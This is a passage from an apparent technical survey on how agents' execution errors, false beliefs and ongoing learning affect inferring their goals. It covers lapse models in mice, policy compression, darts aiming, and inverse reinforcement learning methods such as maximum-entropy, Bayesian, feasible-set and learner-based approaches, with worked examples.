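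A model with three states predicted new choices better than the classic lapse model in every mouse. In one state, which Ashwood and colleagues call "engaged", mice mostly followed the pattern. In the other two, they favoured the left or the right. The median mouse stayed engaged for an average of 24 trials at a time, left-biased for 13 and right-biased for 12. If lapses were independent and occurred on 20% of trials, a run of lapses would last 1.25 trials on average, and the chance that any given 12 trials would all be lapses would be about four in a billion.

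The difference changes what an observer should say about a mouse's abilities. According to the model, one mouse was engaged on about 69% of trials and was right on 90% of those, but it was right only 60% and 58% of the time in the two biased states. Its overall accuracy of 80%, taken alone, could suggest a slightly unreliable animal.

To test whether the states were just a convenient way of dividing up a gradual drift in behaviour, Ashwood and colleagues compared their model with one in which the mouse's strategy changes continuously. The model with discrete states predicted the choices of all 37 mice better. Response times, which they had not used to fit the model, also differed between engaged and biased states in every mouse, and the longest came from the biased states.

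The same approach worked for 24 of 27 people who compared the motion of dots on a screen, although their states were different. They typically had two states and paid attention to the dots in both, but favoured one answer in one state and the opposite answer in the other. A recent study of rats, *Diurnal rhythms of choice*, fitted two kinds of state-switching model and found that they divided each animal's trials in similar ways. This makes the states look less like a product of one formula, but it does not test whether switching happens, because both models assumed it.

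Long runs of lapses rule out the classic formula's assumption that each lapse is an independent coin toss, but they do not rule out exploration. Ashwood and colleagues suggest that an animal might explore in bouts, and experimenters could test this by combining the one-sided changes in reward with a model of hidden states. Ashwood and colleagues also simulated a three-state animal whose average accuracy at each level of evidence was indistinguishable from that of an animal with independent lapses. An observer cannot choose between the models from those averages alone, and should record the order of the trials as well.

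### A cost on complicated policies

An agent may also make errors because a simpler policy is easier to carry out. The psychologists Lucy Lai and Samuel Gershman develop this idea as *policy compression*. The complexity of a policy is the mutual information between states and actions, which measures in bits how much someone could learn about the situation by seeing what the agent does. An agent that always does the same thing has a complexity of zero. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* describes the rationale, which comes from the theory of sending messages through a limited channel: the agent gets as much reward as it can without exceeding a maximum complexity. The solution resembles softmax choice with an extra term:

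π(a | s) ∝ P(a) e^(βQ(s, a))

P(a) is how often the agent takes action a across all situations, and β is higher when the agent's policy can be more complex. The extra term makes the agent favour actions it takes often, so most of its errors are common actions taken in situations where a rare one would be better. According to *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses*, optimally compressed policies are also somewhat random, and depend on how many situations there are and how often each occurs.

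Suppose a worker sees a green light on 80% of trials and a red light on 20%, and earns a point for pressing the button of the same colour. Getting every trial right takes 0.72 bits of information per trial. If the worker can process only 0.25 bits, the best policy is to press green after 98% of green lights and red after 56% of red lights. This earns a point on 90% of trials, compared with 80% for always pressing green.

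An observer who fits ordinary softmax choice will wrongly conclude that the worker cares 16 times as much about being right after a green light as after a red one, even though the points are the same in both cases. To expose the mistake, the observer can make the two lights equally common. A compressed policy will then adjust until its error rate is the same for both colours, whereas a worker who really cared more about green lights would still make more mistakes on red.

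*Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* (2024) found that people behaved much as the theory predicts. Across three tasks, they preferred simpler policies and favoured the actions they took most often, and their policies became even simpler when they had less time. The study also found that models without a limit on complexity could not explain the results.

### Errors an agent can plan around

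A darts player may know exactly where to aim and still miss. Motor noise adds a random error to the action the agent has chosen, so observed actions scatter around the intended one, with small errors more common than large ones. Unlike a lapse, motor noise can change what the agent should aim for.

The highest-scoring area on a dartboard is the triple 20, a narrow strip worth 60 points. Tibshirani, Price and Taylor point out in *A Statistician Plays Darts* that most players aim there regardless of skill, and that many of them should not. The 20 lies between the 1 and the 5, and the 19 between the 3 and the 7. In a simplified game without triples, suppose a player hits the intended number with probability p and otherwise hits either neighbour equally often. Aiming at 20 earns an average of 20p + 3(1 − p), and aiming at 19 earns 19p + 5(1 − p). The 19 is the better target for anyone who hits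 the intended number less than two-thirds of the time.

For the full board, the expected score from aiming at point x is

J(x) = ∫ B(x′) g(x − x′) dx′

where B(x′) is the score at each point on the board and g describes how the player's darts scatter. Füllgraf and Gemmer (2024), in *Maximum Expected Reward Lines If Non Specialist (for darts)*, calculated the best aim for normally distributed scatter. It stays in the triple 20 until the standard deviation exceeds 1.6 cm, which means that only half of the darts land within about 1.8 cm of the target. It then jumps to the triple 19, and drifts towards the bullseye as the player gets worse. If a player scatters twice as much vertically as horizontally, there is a second jump, to the 11 on the left of the board.

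An agent that ignores the noise in its actions can perform badly. The Conversation's *Why the dartboard looks like it does* reports that a poor player who aims at the triple 20 averages 10.2 points a throw, less than the 12.8 they would average by throwing at random.

A darts player who repeatedly aims at the triple 19 may be maximising her score if her darts scatter by 2.5 cm. An observer who ignores the scatter could easily conclude that she prefers 57 points to 60, or does not know the rules. The observer can measure the scatter by asking her to throw at a known target. Tibshirani and colleagues' program needs the scores of only about 50 throws at the bullseye to calculate where a player should aim. The observer could then move her closer to the board, where her darts will scatter less. If she was allowing for her own inaccuracy, she should switch to the triple 20.

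A darts player's aim reveals less the worse she throws. Füllgraf and Gemmer found that when throws scatter with a standard deviation of about 6 cm, the best aim scores hardly more than aiming at the bullseye, so a weak player loses almost nothing by aiming at the wrong place. They assume that players scatter equally wherever they aim, which is not true of professionals.

### What agents learn when something else changes their actions

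The darts player can allow for her noise because she knows about it. Whether a learning agent allows for its own noise depends on its algorithm, as in the cliff example. Langlois and Everitt extend the comparison of algorithms to cases where something else alters the agent's actions.

Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming the agent will take the best action next. Langlois and Everitt prove that it therefore learns the policy that would be optimal if nothing altered the agent's actions, provided the agent tries every action in every state often enough. Sarsa uses the agent's next action instead, which is ambiguous when the action the agent chose can differ from the one that occurs. Langlois and Everitt call the version that uses the chosen action Virtual Sarsa and the version that uses the one that occurred Empirical Sarsa. Evolution strategies try out many policies and keep those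 with the highest total reward, without estimating the value of individual actions.

Langlois and Everitt compared the four algorithms on a small grid where the agent can pass over a bottle of whisky on its way to a goal. The whisky gives a small reward, but afterwards the agent often moves at random:

| Algorithm | What it uses to judge an action | Heads for the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best next action | Yes |
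| Virtual Sarsa | The next action its policy chooses | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | The next action that actually happens | No |
| Evolution strategies | The total reward of the whole policy | No |

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose the whisky is worth 5 points and every step subtracts 1. From the bottle, a sober agent needs 4 more steps to reach the goal and a drunk one needs 20. The route that avoids the bottle takes 6 steps, so it is worth −6. Q-learning values the route past the whisky at 5 − 4 = 1, as if the agent will stay sober, so the agent takes it. Empirical Sarsa learns from the drunken steps and values the same route at 5 − 20 = −15, so the agent goes round.

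Empirical Sarsa accounts for changes to its later actions but still not for changes to the one it is choosing now. A learner driver using this method would avoid roads where her instructor tends to grab the wheel, but once on such a road, she would keep attempting the manoeuvres he always prevents. Only evolution strategies directly optimise for the highest reward the agent can actually get. In another of Langlois and Everitt's tests, where a supervisor could override the agent, the four algorithms learned three different policies from the same reward function.

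An observer who assumes that every agent maximises its actual reward would infer that the Q-learning agent likes whisky enough to put up with the stumbling, but it has the same reward function as the agents that go round. Even knowing the algorithm may not be enough, because what the agent learns also depends on which action the programmer records. If the program stores the move the agent chose and treats the stumbling as part of the environment, like a slippery floor, Q-learning takes the stumbling into account and learns to avoid the bottle.

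## Recovering goals and learned policies from imperfect behaviour

An observer who has chosen an execution model can use it to infer the values that probably produced an agent's actions. In the simplest case, the demonstrator has finished learning and follows a fixed policy with some errors. The observer looks for a reward function that makes the recorded behaviour likely, errors included, and then works out what the demonstrator would do without errors.

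### Maximum-entropy IRL

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues set out to learn the preferences of Pittsburgh taxi drivers from GPS records. They described each route by its *feature counts*, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and assumed that a route's reward is a weighted sum of these counts. Drivers are inconsistent, so sensible weights rarely make every recorded route optimal. Ziebart and colleagues therefore looked for a probability distribution over routes whose average feature counts match the drivers'.

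Many distributions meet that condition. They chose the one with the highest entropy, which favours no route more than the averages require. It has the form

P(ζ) = e^(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

where ζ is a route, f(ζ) lists its feature counts, θ lists the weights, and Z(θ) is the sum of e^(θ·f(ζ)) over all routes. This is softmax choice between whole routes, with the temperature absorbed into the weights.

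The observer then picks the weights that make the recorded routes most likely. If the drivers' average feature counts are f̃, the average log-likelihood of a recorded route is

L(θ) = θ·f̃ − log Z(θ)

Differentiating log Z(θ) gives the average feature counts that the model predicts, so the gradient is

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ)

or observed minus expected feature counts. The observer raises the weight of any feature that the drivers' routes contain more of than the model expects, lowers the weight of any they contain less of, and stops when the two match.

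Suppose a driver chooses between three routes that differ only in their number of left turns. She takes the route with none on 60 of 100 trips, the route with one on 30, and the route with two on 10, so she averages 0.5 left turns per trip. With a weight of 0 on left turns, the model predicts an average of 1, so the gradient is −0.5 and the weight falls. It settles at −0.83, where the model predicts the three routes on 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6% of trips, an average of 0.5.

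The taxi data covered 25 drivers, more than 100,000 miles and a network of over 300,000 road segments. On 7,403 test trips, the fitted model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's, compared with 72.4% for a model that predicted the fastest route. Another model, which applied softmax choice at each junction, scored 77.3%, so most of the improvement came from learning the drivers' preferences rather than from the choice of noise model.

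The formula for whole routes makes wrong predictions when actions have random outcomes. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that it treats luck as something an agent can control. Suppose a safe road has a reward of 1, and a short cut has a reward of 3 half the time and −100 otherwise. After adjusting for the odds, the formula gives the lucky short cut a weight of 0.5 × e³, or about 10, and the safe road a weight of e, or about 2.7. It therefore predicts the lucky outcome 79% of the time, although no driver can make it happen more than half the time.

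*Maximum causal entropy* IRL, which Ziebart developed later, avoids this by counting only the randomness in the agent's own choices. The observer calculates

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ e^(Q(s, a))

and predicts each action with probability e^(Q(s, a) − V(s)). The short cut is now worth its average, −48.5, so the model predicts that almost nobody will take it. The gradient is still observed minus expected feature counts.

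### From the fitted reward to the learned policy

The fitted model predicts the executed policy. To get the learned policy, the observer keeps the reward, discards the noise and plans again, replacing the logarithm above with an ordinary maximum. The driver's learned policy is to always take the route without left turns, although she takes it on only 60% of trips.

The action with the highest Q in the fitted model isn't always the best one, because the model adds value for having a choice. Suppose one road leads to a single route worth 0, and another leads to a junction with two routes worth −0.5 each. The model values the junction at −0.5 + ln 2, or about 0.19, so it ranks the second road higher even though both of that road's routes are worse.

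Planning again also assumes that all variation in the driver's behaviour is error. If she varies her route because she enjoys variety, she has learned the random policy.

### Keeping every plausible reward

Maximum-entropy IRL returns a single set of weights. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead calculate a probability for every reward function R:

P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × Π P(aᵢ | sᵢ, R)

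P(R) is how plausible the observer considered R beforehand, and each P(aᵢ | sᵢ, R) is a softmax probability based on the optimal action values for R. For example, suppose the weight on left turns is equally likely to be 0 or −1. A trip with no left turns has a probability of 33% if the weight is 0 and 67% if it is −1, so one such trip raises the probability of −1 from 50% to 67%, and five in a row raise it to 97%.

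Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator's policy does not change, and they explicitly rule out epsilon-greedy exploration, so their model would not suit the agents beside the cliff. But the model tolerates some other imperfections. In simulations, some agents had stopped Q-learning a little short of the optimal policy, and others planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Ramachandran and Amir's method estimated these agents' rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's did.

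They also prove that an observer who wants to act on the demonstrator's behalf should plan for the average of the possible reward functions. A fixed policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, so its average value over those functions equals its value under the average function.

The policy that is best for the average reward may not be the one the demonstrator most likely learned. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a diner values mushrooms at +1 and a 40% chance that she values them at −3. The average is −0.6, so a waiter choosing for her should leave them out. But she has probably learned to eat them. To infer the learned policy, an observer should calculate the best policy for each possible reward and report how probable each policy is.

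The drawback of Bayesian IRL is the computation it requires. Gleave and Toyer note that researchers had demonstrated it only in relatively simple environments, whereas methods based on maximum causal entropy had scaled to simulated robots.

### Demonstrators of different quality

Recordings often come from several people, some more skilled than others. If the observer pools their data, the fitted reward describes an average of good and bad behaviour. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, give each demonstrator i a *precision* βᵢ, the inverse of a temperature, and a bias bᵢ that shifts the reward weights from the shared θ to θ + bᵢ. The gradient for the shared weights becomes

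Σ βᵢ (f̃ᵢ − f̄ᵢ)

where f̃ᵢ and f̄ᵢ are demonstrator i's observed and expected feature counts. More precise demonstrators therefore have more influence on the result.

Precision and bias affect the fitted weights differently when there are at least two features. Suppose one driver's behaviour fits weights of −0.8 per left turn and −0.4 per mile of local road. A driver whose behaviour fits −1.6 and −0.8 could have the same preferences and twice the precision. A driver whose behaviour fits −1.6 and −0.4 must give the two features different relative weights than the first driver does.

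An observer cannot detect a bias that everyone shares from the data alone. Adding an amount to θ and subtracting it from every bᵢ leaves all the predictions unchanged, so if every driver overrates motorways, the observer needs outside information to find out.

*Ranked demonstrations* supply outside information of one kind. T-REX, which Daniel Brown and colleagues introduced in 2019, takes pairs of recordings in which someone has judged j better than i, and fits a reward that makes these judgements likely:

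P(j better than i) = e^(r(j)) / (e^(r(i)) + e^(r(j)))

Suppose routes can have zero to three left turns, and three drivers make one, two and three. Their average of 2 is above the 1.5 expected from random choice, so maximum-entropy IRL would assign left turns a positive reward. If passengers rank the drivers with fewer turns higher, T-REX assigns left turns a negative reward. Planning for that reward gives a route with no left turns, which none of the drivers took.

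D-REX, from the same group, needs no human judges. It trains a program to imitate the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of noise to the program's actions, and ranks the noisier runs lower. This works only if noise makes the behaviour worse.

Rankings are less useful when demonstrators have different strengths. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that when demonstrators are equally good overall but specialise in different tasks, there is no ranking to learn from. They propose a method that needs neither rankings nor a model of how errors arise.

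### Declaring how bad each demonstrator can be

Kim and colleagues ask the observer to specify, for each demonstrator, a limit on how much less reward that demonstrator's policy earns than the optimal one. They keep every reward function that satisfies all the limits. An earlier paper, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024), also uses known limits like these, but its method requires an optimal demonstrator as well.

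The method describes a policy by its *occupancy* d, the share of its discounted time that it spends taking each action in each state. Rewards are non-negative and sum to 1 over all states and actions. A policy's normalised return is then r·d, the average reward weighted by occupancy. If demonstrator k has occupancy dᵏ and a declared bound of εᵏ, a reward function r is feasible when

r·(d′ − dᵏ) ≤ εᵏ

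for the occupancy d′ of every possible policy. Each of these conditions is linear in r. To avoid checking every policy, Kim and colleagues introduce a number v(s) for each state and require that

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ E[v(s′)] for every state and action

(1 − γ) E[v(s₀)] − r·dᵏ ≤ εᵏ for every demonstrator

where s₀ is the starting state. Standard linear programming software can search the rewards that satisfy all these conditions, which form the intersection of the demonstrators' feasible sets.

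With one state, discounting drops out and the occupancy is how often a demonstrator takes each action. Suppose Cara takes action A 70% of the time and B 30%, and Dan takes A 80% of the time and C 20%. The observer declares a bound of 0.1 on each demonstrator's loss. Under the rewards (0.45, 0.55, 0) for A, B and C, the best action is B, which earns 0.55. Cara earns 0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.48, a loss of 0.07, which is within her bound. Dan earns 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36, a loss of 0.19, which exceeds his bound, so his behaviour excludes this reward.

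| Rewards (A, B, C) | Cara's loss | Dan's loss | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.45, 0.55, 0) | 0.07 | 0.19 | No |
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.06 | 0.06 | Yes |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.30 | 0.20 | No |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The observer rules out the rewards (1, 0, 0) even though both demonstrators mostly take A. If A were worth that much more than the alternatives, Cara and Dan would be losing more reward than the observer assumes is possible.

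Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the feasible set of rewards. Kim and colleagues prove that the set shrinks exactly when some reward in the existing set would make the new demonstrator's loss exceed its bound.

### What the bounds guarantee

The guarantees limit how badly the truly optimal policy could score under any reward that remains feasible. Let d* be that policy's occupancy. Kim and colleagues prove that its loss is at most the smallest value of

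‖d − d*‖₁ + ε

over all the demonstrators and mixtures of them, where ‖d − d*‖₁ adds up the differences in occupancy and a mixture's ε is the average of its members' bounds. The argument has two steps. A mixture cannot lose more than its ε under a feasible reward. And because no reward exceeds 1, the returns of the mixture and the optimal policy cannot differ by more than the distance between their occupancies.

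If always taking A is optimal, Dan's distance from it is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so the theorem limits the loss to 0.5. But in this example, always taking A loses at most 0.125, under the worst feasible reward, (0.25, 0.375, 0.375).

The distance in this theorem is small only if some demonstrator, or some mixture, behaves almost optimally. The *coverage* theorem drops that requirement. Take a wrong reward r̃, under which the optimal policy loses more than δ, and a right reward r′, under which it loses nothing. Demonstrator k's loss under r̃ is then the sum of three terms:

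- the optimal policy's loss under r̃
- (r̃ − r′)·(d* − dᵏ)
- demonstrator k's loss under r′

The first term exceeds δ. If the middle term is positive and demonstrator k's loss under r′ is within δ of the declared bound εᵏ, the sum exceeds εᵏ, so demonstrator k excludes r̃. If the demonstrators together exclude every such r̃, no remaining reward makes the optimal policy lose more than δ. The demonstrators can all be poor, provided their mistakes are different enough and the bounds are close to their actual losses.

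Setting the bounds higher than necessary therefore increases the worst-case loss. If the true rewards are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), Cara and Dan each lose 0.06. Lowering their bounds from 0.1 to 0.06 reduces the worst-case loss of always taking A from 0.125 to 0.075.

Neither theorem excludes equal rewards. To get a useful reward from the feasible set, Kim and colleagues choose the one that most favours the average demonstrator over a policy the observer believes is much worse, such as acting at random. For Cara and Dan, this reward is about (0.61, 0.28, 0.11). Planning with it gives a policy of always taking A, which neither of them follows.

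### Cases where the older methods stay wrong

Kim and colleagues also construct cases where maximum-entropy IRL and T-REX fail. Suppose that, in a choice between two actions, one demonstrator takes the right action 99% of the time and has a bound of 0.01, while some others always take the wrong action and have a bound of 1, which excludes nothing. The recovery theorem limits the loss to 0.03, however many bad demonstrators there are. Maximum-entropy IRL adds up the demonstrators' evidence, so 27 bad ones are enough to make the wrong action look at least 0.5 better, even if the observer gives the good demonstrator a precision of 10 and each bad one a precision of 1.

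This proof covers precisions that the observer fixes in advance. Estimating them from behaviour would not by itself solve the problem, because people who always make the same wrong choice look very precise.

The counterexample to T-REX has three actions. A good demonstrator always takes the best action, two middling ones take it 1% of the time and otherwise take a second action, and a bad one always takes the third. The rankings correctly place each of the other three demonstrators above the bad one. T-REX gives all the reward to the second action, because two of the three comparisons favour it. But the rankings include no comparisons between the good demonstrator and the middling ones, and adding those two is enough to correct the result. The feasible-set method also has an advantage here, because the observer has declared a bound of zero for the good demonstrator, which identifies that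 demonstrator as the one to trust.

Kim and colleagues tested their method on a grid of 20 by 20 squares with 20 portals that work as short cuts. In one version, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each knew a single, different portal. The table gives the average loss of the truly optimal policy under the fitted reward, over 20 random maps:

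| | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing knowledge | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The results for one portal each are what we would expect from the coverage theorem, since no demonstrator was close to optimal. All the demonstrators had the same declared bound, 0.1, and the same precision, so these values gave the maximum-entropy method no information about which demonstrators were better.

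Kim and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score solutions to arithmetic problems. Each of five artificial demonstrators could use one tool, such as "add" or "divide", and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The test measured how often the trained model scored a correct solution above one with a single wrong tool. With the feasible-set method, it did so 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five. With the maximum-entropy method, it averaged 32%, worse than guessing. Part of the difference may come from the comparison policy, which wrote "unknown" for every tool and so gave the feasible-set method examples of the demonstrators' kind of mistake.

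### Where the bounds could come from

The guarantees depend on bounds that the observer may not know. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous bounds and gradually lowering them while checking how well the results perform on separate data. This check requires an independent measure of performance.

A bound that is too low is hard to detect from the constraints alone, because equal rewards satisfy any bound and so the feasible set is never empty. If the true rewards in Cara and Dan's case were (1, 0, 0), the declared bounds would exclude them but still allow many others. The remaining rewards become nearly equal as the bounds fall, which can be a sign that a bound is too low, but uninformative demonstrations can also leave nearly equal rewards in the set.

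A better source of bounds on an agent's mistakes is a task whose rewards the observer controls. A taxi company could spend a week paying its drivers only for speed, measure how much time each driver loses compared with the fastest routes, and use those losses to set bounds for ordinary trips. This assumes that drivers make similar mistakes in both cases, which may be wrong if they concentrate harder when the company pays for speed.

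The bounds also have to suit the scale of the rewards. On the grid, a total reward of 1 is divided among 400 squares with five actions each, an average of 0.0005 per square-action pair. A bound of 0.1 cannot exclude any reward function whose largest value is 0.1 or less, so a bound that is strict in a small problem can be lenient in a large one.

### Acting well on false beliefs

None of the noise models above describes a driver who takes a detour because she wrongly thinks a bridge is closed. An observer who assumes she knows the bridge is open will look for a reward that explains the detour.

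Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, use tasks whose rewards the observer knows to estimate what a person believes their actions will do. They use the equations for maximum causal entropy, but calculate the expected value of the next state from the person's beliefs. With the rewards fixed, they search for the beliefs that make the person's actions most likely. They then use those beliefs to infer the rewards in new tasks.

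A single task is not enough to infer what someone believes their actions will do. If they always head for the same target, the observer can explain almost anything they do by supposing that they expect every action to take them there. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different targets. They can also limit the inferred beliefs to outcomes that some real action could produce, which helps when the person's actual beliefs are close to the truth.

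In a simulated grid with a misinformed demonstrator, ordinary maximum-entropy IRL failed to recover the rewards, but adding the demonstrator's estimated beliefs made the recovered rewards accurate. The observer can then calculate two policies from the same reward. Planning with the driver's beliefs gives her learned policy, the detour, while planning with the real road network gives the route over the bridge, which she would want if she knew the bridge was open.

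Reddy and colleagues tried this with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which players fire thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, and their actions made more sense in a slower version of the game, as if they underestimated gravity. The researchers then built an assistant that worked out where each player expected an action to take the craft, and chose the action whose real effect came closest. Players succeeded significantly more often with this help, and their average agreement that the game did what they intended rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

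The improvement is only indirect evidence that the estimated beliefs were right. The assistant also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, and a slower craft may be easier to land whatever the player believes.

Even small differences in how the world works can matter. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, study a related case, in which a learner imitates a demonstrator whose actions have different effects, like someone driving another model of car. They prove that the mismatch costs the learner at most

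γ R d / (1 − γ)²

where R is the largest reward in absolute value and d is the largest difference between the two sets of transition probabilities, added up over the possible next states. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, moving one percentage point of probability from one outcome to another gives d = 0.02 and a limit of 1.8, when the largest possible return is 10.

When no task has known rewards, the observer has to infer beliefs and rewards together, which is much harder because a change in one can compensate for a change in the other. The driver's detour fits a strong dislike of bridges as well as it fits a belief that the bridge is closed. Reddy and colleagues tested a variant of SERD, a method that estimates both at once, on their simulated grid. It did better than random but much worse than estimating the beliefs first, though that approach had extra tasks with known rewards to learn from.

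One well-chosen task can help a great deal in telling explanations apart. Suppose the observer thinks it equally likely that the driver took the detour because she dislikes the bridge or because she wrongly believes it is closed. The observer then offers her a bonus for arriving quickly. If she would now take the bridge 80% of the time if she dislikes it, but only 10% of the time if she believes it is closed, another detour raises the probability of the false belief from 50% to 82%.

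## Inferring goals from an agent that is still learning

Maximum-entropy IRL and its relatives treat every recorded choice as a sample from one policy, but an agent that is still learning produces data from several. Suppose a woman has lunch at café A or café B on each of 30 days. She goes to each café five times in the first 10 days, then to A on 19 of the next 20. An observer who pools the data sees a 24 to 6 split and, assuming softmax choice with a temperature of 1, infers a value difference of ln(24/6) = 1.39. The same calculation gives 0 for the first 10 days and ln 19 = 2.94 for the last 20, so the pooled figure does not describe her preferences in either period.

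An observer could discard the early choices, but 20 choices are not many. A 95% confidence interval for the later difference runs from about 1.1 to 6.7, which still includes 1.39. Discarding the early choices also loses the evidence that her choices changed. She seems to have started with no preference, so something she experienced at the cafés may have produced one. Stuart Russell asked in 1998 whether an observer could infer a reward function by watching an agent while it learns instead of afterwards (cited in Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021, *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*).

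### What a change of behaviour reveals

*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) drops the assumption that a human demonstrator's policy is fixed. In its simplest example, a person presses one of two buttons. Button A gives an apple and button B a banana, but sometimes the fruits are swapped. If this happens half the time, someone who knows it has no reason to prefer either button, so her choices are not evidence of which fruit she likes.

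A learner who doesn't know how the buttons work reacts to the fruit she gets. Suppose the fruit she prefers is worth 1 and the other −1, and she starts by valuing both buttons at 0 and makes softmax choices with a temperature of 1. If her first press of A gives an apple, she will press A again 73% of the time if she prefers apples and 27% if she prefers bananas. A second press of A therefore raises the probability that she prefers apples from 50% to 73%, even though she has drawn the wrong lesson from a coincidence. When swaps are rare, the choices of someone who understands the buttons are better evidence of preference than the learner's.

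Giles and Chan adapt Bayesian IRL to use this kind of evidence. For each possible reward function, the observer simulates a learner with the same experiences, updates that learner's action values, and calculates how likely the real person's next actions were.

In simulations with small random environments, a single run by a Q-learning agent revealed less about its goal than a single run by an agent that already knew the task. Over many runs the learner revealed more, as it reacted to a variety of outcomes while the experienced agent mostly repeated the same behaviour. On a larger grid, the learner revealed more only when both agents' choices were fairly random.

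### Working backwards from improving policies

Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, assume that each policy improves on the one before it in a particular way, called *soft policy improvement*. The agent works out the value Q of each action under its old policy, π₁, counting randomness in its later choices as a small benefit. Its new policy is then

π₂(a | s) ∝ e^(Q(s, a)/τ)

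An observer who knows both policies can reverse this step. The reward function

r(s, a) = τ ln π₂(a | s) + τγ E[D(s′)]

explains the change, where D(s′) measures how much the two policies differ in the next state (their Kullback–Leibler divergence). The agent's real reward function may be different, but Jacq and colleagues prove that both have the same optimal policy. The observer also has to know the temperature, the discount factor and how the environment responds to actions.

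They first tested this on a small grid. The learner scored −19.7 when it moved at random and 0.72 after one improvement to its policy. The observer used those two policies to recover a reward function whose optimal policy scored 5.68, the highest possible score.

Observers normally see actions rather than policies. Jacq and colleagues therefore estimate each policy from a sample of actions, then look for one reward function that fits all the changes. They tried this on four kinds of learner, with 1,000 observed actions per update:

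| How the agent learned | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps towards the optimal policy | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer always assumed soft policy improvement, with a temperature of 0.7 when the true value was 0.3. It still outscored three of the learners, and it scored below the Q-learning agent by less than the variation between runs.

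The researchers also tested simulated robots, scaling the scores so that the learner's first observed score was 0 and its last was 1. The observer scored between 1.40 and 1.54 on three tasks, but −0.99 on a fourth, in which a robot called Hopper has to move without falling over. Jacq and colleagues suspect that Hopper fell so often early in training that the observer inferred that lying on the ground was rewarding. The researchers stopped watching each learner while it still had room to improve, which makes the observer's scores above 1 less surprising.

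### Assuming gradient steps

Learners sometimes get worse before they get better. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, therefore assume only that the agent adjusts its policy in the direction that raises its expected reward fastest, known as the gradient. A step in that direction can still make the policy worse if it is too large. If the reward is a weighted sum of features with weights ω, each update to the policy's parameters θ is

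θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + αₜ Gₜ ω

where αₜ is the learning rate and Gₜ describes how the expected feature counts respond to each parameter. The observer chooses the weights that bring the predicted steps as close as possible to the actual ones, by least squares.

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between A and B, and its only parameter is the log-odds of choosing A. If A is worth d more than B and the agent chooses A with probability p, the gradient of its expected reward is p(1 − p)d. An observer sees one gradient step, with learning rate α, raise p from 50% to 73%. This raises the log-odds from 0 to 1, so α × 0.25 × d = 1 and αd = 4. The observer can't find d without knowing α, because a fast learner with a weak preference could take the same step as a slow learner with a strong one.

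The next gradient step should add 4 × 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.79, to the log-odds and take the agent to 86%. Under soft policy improvement, the agent should stay at 73%, because this rule reaches its final policy in one step when a choice has no later consequences. Both rules fit the first two policies perfectly, but the third policy can distinguish them.

Ramponi and colleagues first assume that the observer can see the policy's parameters. They then estimate the parameters from the agent's actions instead. They also estimate the learning rates together with the reward weights. On a grid with five kinds of terrain, their method recovered the weights for a gradient learner and for three learners that used other rules. Jacq and colleagues' method failed on the gradient learner and needed more updates than theirs for two of the other learners.

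Ramponi and colleagues' method also found a useful reward for Hopper. But they gave it a short list of relevant features, including how far the robot had moved, whereas the older method had to fit a neural network. Some of the improvement may have come from the features rather than from the assumption about learning.

Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, also assume gradient steps and hidden policy parameters, but they represent the reward with a neural network, so nobody has to choose features. Their other change is to pool small bundles of consecutive runs, because a single run contains too few actions to estimate a policy well and pooling every run mixes early policies with late ones. This works if the agent learns slowly enough for its policy to stay nearly constant within each bundle.

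They tested the method on an agent that made 5,000 runs of 15 steps on a 7-by-7 grid, in bundles of 15 runs. A policy trained on the recovered reward averaged 57.8 points, compared with 57.5 for one trained on the real reward. The first 750 runs were enough to recover the rough shape of the reward. When the observer assumed that the agent's network had 32 hidden units instead of the true 16, the average fell to 46.9.

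The observer in these tests knew the learning rate. Sivakumar and colleagues also prove a limit on the error from bundling, but it is too loose to explain their results. With their discount factor of 0.999, the limit is informative only if successive policies differ by less than about 0.00002 in probability.

### How long a learner keeps trying a worse option

In a *multi-armed bandit* problem, a player repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, whose average payouts are unknown at first. An expert who always plays the best arm reveals nothing about how much worse the others are. Guo and colleagues show that a learner's choices can reveal these differences, even to an observer who never sees the payouts.

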